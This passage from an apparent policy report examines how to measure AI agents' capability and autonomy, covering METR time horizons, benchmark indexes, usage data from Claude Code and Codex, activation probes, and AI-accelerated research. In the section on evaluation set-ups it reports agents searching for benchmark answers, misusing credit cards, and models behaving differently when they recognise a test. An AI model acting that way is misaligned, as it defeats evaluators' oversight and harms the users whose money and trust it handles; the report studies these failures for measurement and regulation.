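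Lewis admits that time horizons have a real zero and real multiples. In METR's corrected figures, the horizon is 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. But if capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not extraordinary.

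Both scales rank the models in the same order and fit the same results, so the data cannot show which one measures capability evenly. Lewis leans towards the logarithmic scale because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If he is right, exponential growth in horizons reflects fairly steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian's results are consistent with this view. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly after rescaling. But their scale also depends on an assumed curve, so the match does not prove that its units are equal.

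Researchers began combining many benchmarks into indexes because of saturation and the opposite problem, that a weak model and a very weak one both score 0%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones, and the research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score is a logistic function of its capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, the same kind of curve that METR uses.

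Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Q scores 88%. With a slope of 1, the curve puts Q two units above P. On a harder benchmark, Q scores 27% and model R scores 73%, so R is two units above Q and four above P. Neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap between P and R well, because P would score about 5% on the hard one and R about 98% on the easy one.

The size of a unit of capability depends on the curve fitted to the benchmark scores. A logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as equal steps, whereas a straight line would make the first step about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis points out that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits Epoch's data about as well as the logistic curve. The numbers on the scale are also a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and 150 after Epoch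 changed the scale.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, because designers write new ones to separate current models. Epoch's index and METR's chart both show faster progress from 2024. Lewis suspects that both measures came to depend on harder, multi-step tests just as developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. If so, the two charts would share a distortion instead of confirming each other, though Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* acknowledges that the three measures in which it found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and may not represent other work.

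An index therefore lets a regulator rank models over a wider range, but it does not provide equal units. Lewis recommends asking narrower questions and answering them with indicators that are meaningful in themselves, such as security incidents or insurance premiums. For the invoice agent, money lost to forged invoices would be a good indicator, since €1,000 lost is the same amount this year and next.

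### One score, one set-up

Every score also depends on conditions the evaluator chose, including the scaffold, prompts, tools and token budget. An agent that runs out of tokens at one million might have succeeded with two million, which a customer with more money could buy.

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025 to compare agents under common conditions and report what they cost to run. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so an evaluator cannot assume that the highest setting shows a model's best performance.

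They also used language models to search the agents' logs. Some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards while booking flights. Such shortcuts can make a score too high, while a poor scaffold or a small budget makes it too low. A score therefore measures what an agent achieved under one set-up, which may differ from the most its model can do.

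METR has found it hard to establish that maximum. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR concluded that these tasks could not provide the bound and that it would need to develop additional hard tasks.

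In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A regulator that worked this way would depend on the company it was regulating for much of its evidence, although it is sensible to ask developers because they often know best how to get good results from their models.

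Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, either taking more care than they would in real use or doing less than they can. Evaluators can't detect either effect from the score alone, but they can make their tests more realistic and check the logs for signs that the model recognised the test.

### Work that no program can score

Even an exact measurement of how well agents do METR's software tasks would leave open how well they do other work. For example, an agent might pass a bookkeeping test because the ledger shows the right balance at the end, but a supervisor who read the work might reject it because the agent paid for 44 chairs on an order for 40 without recording why. Such differences help explain why agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole. Witkin points out that in METR's first study no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks,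 and argues that this should have been the main result. The 30% figure is out of date because it describes models from early 2025, but the objection to relying on tidy tasks still applies.

The time a task takes people predicts an AI agent's success better in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found a weak relationship, a METR study of video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon is of little use where the relationship is weak. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the type of task and on the people who set the human times.

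The largest known gap in agents' capability is between work that is easy to check and work that requires judgement. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but are significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating opponents. One likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct results, which is easiest when a program can check them.

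Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgement in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if an evaluation can pass the bar without being worth using. METR's ratings are the better guide here because they also show the improvement over the year.

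In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had also included conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, so it is building up results on this kind of work. But Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Graders may disagree or become stricter from one year to the next, and a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no numerical size to plot against METR's hours.

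METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. It thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though it expressed some uncertainty about this.

The size of the gap in ordinary work is uncertain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index. METR did not measure those horizons directly, so the large gaps Naam found depend on the index's assumptions as well as METR's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that is right, a growth rate from METR's tasks may not apply to office work either.

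### Which uses survive

The exact level of a time horizon has the weakest support. METR reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A measured horizon of eight hours could therefore be anywhere from four to sixteen, and slow experts or a poor scaffold could add further uncertainty.

The past trend is better supported, as long as the definition of the time horizon stays the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the length of the longest tasks at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human experts, who also fail more often at longer tasks. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Extending a trend into the future is riskier. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post by Jonas Moss, fitted four reasonable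 statistical models to METR's data. All four fitted equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

Capability scores are most reliable for ranking models, because two models that attempt the same tasks in the same set-up share many of the errors. If experts took too long over a task, for example, that tends to lengthen both models' horizons. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6 still has a horizon of more than seven hours, well above the five or so of Opus 4.5. Lewis also accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of greater capability, even if nobody can say how much greater. A regulator could therefore use scores to decide which new models to examine first, but not to rank two models with similar scores, since a few tasks that happen to suit one of them could reverse the order.

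## Measuring how independently agents operate

A time horizon does not distinguish between the two versions of the invoice agent, so a regulator who wants to know which one pays without asking needs other evidence. Researchers have tried to measure independence using the code that runs an agent, records of how people use it, and the activity inside its model. Different companies hold these kinds of evidence, which limits what an outsider can measure.

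### Reading the code

An inspector can grade an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) do this by scoring the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that passes a model's output to tools, people and other agents. Reading the code is cheaper than a test run and avoids the risk that a dangerous agent does damage during the test. They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which developers make many of the relevant choices through named settings.

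They score five attributes. Actions and environment determine the agent's possible impact, and the other three determine how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | What the inspector looks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code | Whether code execution is switched off |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container, so it can't directly alter its host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine | The container setting |
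| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible order, limited number of exchanges | No limit | The maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user on when to stop | Never consults the user | A setting of "always", "terminate" or "never" |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Logging and display functions |

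Actions and environment are closer to what this report calls authority than to autonomy, so a regulator would do better to keep the five scores separate.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest grade for actions and seven got it for working without consulting a user, but all ten kept at least some logs. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings. Composio was an exception and consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. If most developers keep the default settings, a regulator could influence many agents at once by persuading the makers of a few frameworks to choose safer defaults.

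The raters' overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.67 for orchestration but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which AutoGen's settings don't describe. Human involvement was hard to grade because one agent in an application may talk to the user while directing several others that never do. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions come before the approval, and their grades don't record that.

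The invoice agent has the same problem. Both versions involve an employee in some steps but not all, so an inspector would probably give both the middle grade. If the vendor had built the approval request into the payment tool and set the agent to "never", both would get the highest grade. For this agent, reading the code works better than scoring it, because an inspector who kept reading would find the rule that compares each payment with €500 and know exactly how the versions differ.

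If the firm enters the €500 on a settings page, the inspector needs the firm's settings as well as the vendor's code. Even a careful reading of the code can't show whether the employee looks at an invoice before approving it.

### Watching agents in use

Usage records can show what people do with the controls they have. Anthropic's study of 18 February 2026 used two sources. The company's public programming interface supplied a sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool, from a wide range of customers, but the company could not reliably link these into sessions. Claude Code supplied whole sessions, but from one product that people use mostly for programming. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the data themselves and relied on Claude to classify it.

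One measure of autonomy in Claude Code is the length of each turn, from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

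These 45 minutes can't be compared directly with the time horizon of nearly five hours that METR had measured for Claude Opus 4.5. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take a human expert, while the length of a turn is the time the agent itself spends on whatever its user asked for, whether or not it succeeds. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would do seven and a half hours of human work in a 45-minute turn, but one that spends most of the turn waiting for a slow program to finish would do much less.

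Turn length would distinguish the two versions of the invoice agent, but not reliably. Version 1 stops at every payment, so its turns might last a minute. Version 2 might pay 40 small invoices before it reaches a large one and stops. In a month with many large invoices, Version 2's turns would get shorter even though the firm had not changed its permissions.

Approvals and interruptions provide more direct evidence of supervision. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction. In either case, a regulator who counted only approvals would miss much of the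 supervision.

The agent also stops on its own, and it asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only some of these stops give a person control over a risky step. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to request missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in an agent session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period.

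Claude rated each tool call made through the public interface from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and most calls were low-risk. About 80% of all calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The true share with human involvement is probably lower, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having it when they had none. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

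Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. The percentage also depends on counting actions instead of agents. A programming agent that edits 500 files counts 500 times, while an agent that reads ten documents and makes one payment counts 11 times. The share of agents that sometimes do something irreversible could therefore be much higher. Anthropic also can't always tell what happened after a call. For example, it could not determine whether the autonomous cryptocurrency trades in one group of calls were real.

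A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used similar records from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 to examine who makes the decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude took about ten actions per prompt. That rose to about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and fell to about eight when the user kept control of execution.

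This measure comes closer than turn length to what a regulator wants to know, because a faster computer doesn't change who made a decision. But the study excludes non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody is in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity. It probably also includes the most autonomous agents.

### Whether models could handle more autonomy

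Anthropic inferred from its February figures that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it called a "deployment overhang". If that is right, users could make agents more autonomous just by relaxing their controls, without any new model.

The company's main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when a new model came out, which is good evidence that capability was not the only cause. But the smooth trend doesn't show that the longer turns went well, and a changing mix of users could also have produced it. The internal figures are ambiguous because the models improved between August and December. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, not because they had been too cautious before. A 50% success rate in METR's test also doesn't establish that a model can "handle" a task unsupervised. A better test would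 compare results for similar users with the same model and tasks, varying only the supervision.

Figures from August 2026 suggest that users were already granting agents more autonomy than their settings implied. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. When the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time.

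A 97% approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than programmers who were. Even so, a record that someone approved an action is weak evidence that anyone controlled it. For version 1, a regulator would learn more from how long the employee spends on each invoice and whether they catch a fake one planted by an auditor.

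On 14 August, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans to a mode where software checks each action and the user usually doesn't. Since then, the share of sessions without manual approval has depended on that default as well as on users' trust, so it can't be compared directly with the February figures.

OpenAI has published data on Codex, its competing agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile, employees ran it for about 71 hours a day, equivalent to almost three agents working around the clock. The total can exceed 24 hours because it adds up the time of agents running simultaneously. It includes pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses, but not longer ones. One person's daily total can't be compared with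 Anthropic's 45 minutes, which is the length of a single turn.

The figure for these heaviest users inside OpenAI had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. The 99th percentile among outside customers also rose, by about 25% for organisations and 50% for individuals, but from a much lower level. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined how people use agents, usage would be similar wherever the same model was available. The large difference suggests that cost, permissions and habits limit many people's use of them. This is better evidence for an overhang than Anthropic's comparison with METR, although OpenAI's staff are unusually skilled users and running time doesn't measure success.

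OpenAI also estimated how long the delegated tasks would take an experienced person, which is closer to what a time horizon measures. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 80.6% of individual users had made at least one request for more than 30 minutes of human work, 70.2% for more than an hour and 25.6% for more than eight hours. The share above eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. A model made these estimates from a 0.1% sample of users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. The estimates include requests that Codex failed to complete, so a user who asked for a week's work and didn't get it would still be in the top group.

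Small differences in definition can change such figures considerably. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), also citing OpenAI data, reported that more than 60% of users run several Codex tasks at once at some point during the day. In the data from Johnston and colleagues, which count only tasks that run in separate conversations and overlap for at least 30 seconds, only about a third of outside users did so at any point in a week. A weekly share should be higher than a daily one, so the two counts must differ in what they treat as a task or in whom they include.

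Many programmers could probably have given their agents more autonomy than they did. Nobody has measured how much more, and the evidence comes mainly from software, where people can test an agent's work before they rely on it. In accounting, by contrast, a firm whose agent pays a forged invoice may not find out until the real supplier complains.

### Reading the model's internals

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes examining a model's internal workings, which code and usage records don't describe. As a model processes text, it produces large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict some property from them.

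*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes probes for three properties. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are from task to task. Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal when its first attempts fail.

The same approach could also change the properties. Training a probe yields a direction v in activation space. Adding αv to the activations h at a chosen layer should strengthen the property when α is positive and weaken it when α is negative. Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". They imagine regulators setting limits for each industry, insurers charging more for agents with high readings, and a ceiling for all developers. They also expect activations to be harder for a deceptive agent to manipulate than its visible behaviour.

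The paper contains no experiments. It builds on a 2024 study in which researchers read and adjusted a chatbot's representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. That is quite different from measuring how persistent the chatbot itself is.

The closest test so far supports only part of the idea. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for five traits, including autonomy and persistence, on an open model from the Qwen family. Yap then ran the model through 50 short scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Without adjustment, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. When Yap strengthened the autonomy direction, that share fell to 5%, and the model searched and ran code instead. Strengthening it much further made the model stop using tools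 altogether.

All five directions mainly changed whether the model asked or acted, so the other traits could not be adjusted separately. Strengthening "persistence" made the model ask less but also give up sooner. A probe for risk-taking predicted its trait about as well as the probe for eagerness to use tools, but adjusting the model along the risk-taking direction only suppressed activity. A probe can therefore find a pattern that accompanies a behaviour without causing it, and a legal limit on the probe's reading might not change what the agent does.

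The probes may also have partly detected the wording of the prompts rather than the traits themselves, because Yap trained them on pairs of prompts written to bring out more or less of each trait. The experiment used one model, and its measures of autonomy and deference were both based on whether the model asked the user anything.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied goals more directly in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had an open OpenAI model navigate small mazes and used probes to reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. In those cases the model was apparently heading for the goal but was mistaken about where things were, which an observer could not have known from the moves alone.

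The study also raises two difficulties for the sliders. First, linear probes, the simple kind that Boddy and Joseph propose, identified only 39% of the squares in 11-by-11 mazes, while a more complex probe identified 76%. Second, editing the activations in a single layer did not change the model's moves, so Arghal and colleagues had to edit every layer at once. They describe the causal link as an open question.

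Researchers have shown that they can shift one model's tendency to ask or act. The attempt to control persistence failed, and neither study tested preference rigidity. No one has linked probe readings to accident rates, and an insurer or regulator would need that link before setting a limit.

If the scaffold enforces the invoice agent's €500 limit, even a perfect probe could not find it in the model, because the model may process a €480 invoice the same way in both versions. A probe could instead help show whether the model tends to guess or to ask when the order and the invoice disagree. This tendency matters more in version 2, where nobody checks the small payments.

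### What developers disclose

A regulator without access to any of this can start with what companies publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, covering 45 items for each, but did not test the agents. They graded autonomy by the user's role, on the five-level scale from operator (L1) to observer (L5).

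Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 or L5. Agents that businesses build on commercial platforms were often at L3 to L5 once deployed, when an e-mail or a database change can start them without a person. Levels also varied within a product. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, need approval for actions by default, but a business can let them run in the background without approval. A regulator can learn that range from an index, but not which setting a particular customer chose.

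Information about controls was incomplete. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. Twelve of the 30 gave users no way to monitor use, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit.

Safety information was scarcer still. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 items on safety, evaluation and social impact. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A company with an empty entry may have tested its agent and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four made substantive comments.

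### What a regulator can obtain

For the invoice agent, the evidence is spread across three companies.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What an outsider can get without their help |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code | The vendor | The code of open-source products |
| The €500 limit and account permissions | The firm | Default settings, if the vendor documents them |
| The model's tool calls | The model developer and the vendor | Whatever totals they choose to publish |
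| Approvals, refusals and payments | The firm, and perhaps the vendor | Usually nothing |
| Activations | Whoever runs the model | Activations of models that anyone can download |

Code inspection requires the fewest resources of the three methods, but 23 of the 30 agents in the index are fully closed-source. The other seven publish their framework's code, but not each customer's settings. Usage studies have so far come mostly from the companies that sell the agents, and those companies choose the measures and the dates. Anthropic can see that a customer's agent called a payment tool, but not whether one of the customer's employees reviewed the payment afterwards.

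The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, has found one way to study agents' use without the developers' records. Its study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The study sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, and estimated their use from download counts. The share of use that went to tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%.

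The institute also tried the method with the UK's financial authorities to track tools that let agents make payments. Such tracking could give a regulator early warning that these agents are spreading. But a download doesn't prove that anyone used the tool, and private tools don't appear in public collections. Stein also notes that tools determine what an agent can do, while its autonomy depends on how someone configures it. Both versions of the invoice agent would appear in these figures as the same payment tool.

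Outsiders sometimes get more information by agreement with a company. METR (2026) reviewed the version it received of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, and published that review with an updated one that anticipated changes to the public version. Such an arrangement depends on the company's cooperation, and this one covered a model developer's own assessment of its risks. To find out how version 2 behaves, a regulator would need to ask the firm that uses it for the payment limit, the log of payments made without approval, and the times when the employee opened and approved the other payments.

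## Why capability and autonomy change so quickly

The firm's answers in the regulator's file would soon be out of date, because the firm could raise the €500 limit in an afternoon and the vendor could replace the model a month later.

Tests also become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, a result quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a regulator had decided in March that a score of 50% marked an exceptional system, a model would have passed that threshold within eight months.

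Several causes lie behind this pace, and some of them need no new model.

### Training on work that a program can check

A language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning works best in programming and mathematics because a program can easily run code or check a mathematical answer millions of times. Newsroom America contrasts these fields with choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

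METR's June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 fits this explanation. The model did well on hard software problems, but on an open-ended research task METR saw it focus on poorly chosen measures of success. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions. Training is probably not the whole reason, since companies also have a motive to work hardest on programming, where they have many customers.

The invoice agent could be uneven in the same way. A vendor can train it on thousands of old invoices whose correct ledger entries are known. It is much harder to train it to tell whether a supplier's excuse is honest, because often nobody finds out whether it was.

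### Better scaffolds, more computation and lower prices

Engineers can improve an agent after the model is finished. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than with the standard set-up. Combining agents can have a similar effect. In ExxonMobil's data-repair system, a supervising agent turned a group of C3 agents into a C4 system.

People also learn to use the tools. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from early 2026, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year and about 1.6 times as fast soon after. It attributes the increase to better tooling and changed working habits as well as stronger models.

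Another way to get more from a model is to spend more computation on each task, for example by making several attempts. Suppose an agent completes a programming task 30% of the time. If its attempts are independent and a program can recognise a correct result, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real attempts are less independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, so repeating those would have wasted money. If no program can recognise a correct result, a person has to check all five. Longer reasoning also uses more computation, but Kapoor and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons.

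AI companies can afford far more computation than their customers. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), puts the difference at "like 10,000x". He was speaking loosely, but a test run on a customer's budget could still understate what a developer can do with the same model.

Falling prices then bring this capability to smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

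If prices keep falling at the average rate, the invoice agent's vendor could have 13 copies check every invoice next year for what one check costs now. After two years, the price would be 1/169 of today's, and a corner shop might be able to afford a system that only a bank can afford now. A regulator would then have many more agents to deal with, even if the best model had not improved.

### Autonomy without a new model

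Autonomy can rise as soon as someone changes a setting. Experienced users of Claude Code stopped approving each action, and Anthropic changed the product's default in August 2026. Neither change required retraining a model, and a test of the model would not have detected either one.

Autonomy can also fall overnight. If version 2 pays a forged invoice, the firm may go back to approving every payment itself, even though the model's ability to process invoices has not changed.

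### AI used in AI research

These changes could speed up further if AI helps build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far this is already happening at one company.

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on its review of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither asked for nor received access to them.

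The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating them from when most of its employees could start using them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, so a year of progress at that rate equals about two years at the earlier rate.

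| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with its overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that the public can't see.

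A one-time jump could explain part of the result. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump is easier for a regulator to handle than a steeper trend, because they can adjust a threshold once and then carry on as before.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate of 1.9, and progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October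 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is believable, but outsiders can check only the benchmark trend and have to trust METR for the rest. Even full publication might not settle the matter, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

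The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show some of what redaction can hide. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from other figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

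METR disclosed some limits on its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had completed it.

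Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it concerns well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to other work. The estimate gives no separate figures for the stages of training. METR did not find that AI is improving itself without people. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

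### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave this little weight. It had already objected to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, as it explained in May. In a separate METR survey that month, AI users reported a median speed-up of three times, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value from their work (METR, 2026). In an earlier METR experiment with early-2025 tools, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower.

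Output is harder to misjudge. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where U is the increase in a researcher's total output, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time once spent coding. Eight times as much code therefore makes a researcher only 2.8 times as productive, because the other half of the job takes as long as before.

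This assumes new code is worth as much as old code. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, M falls to about 4.4 and U to about 2.1. Researchers also use AI to build things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and these may add little value. After allowing for such problems, Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

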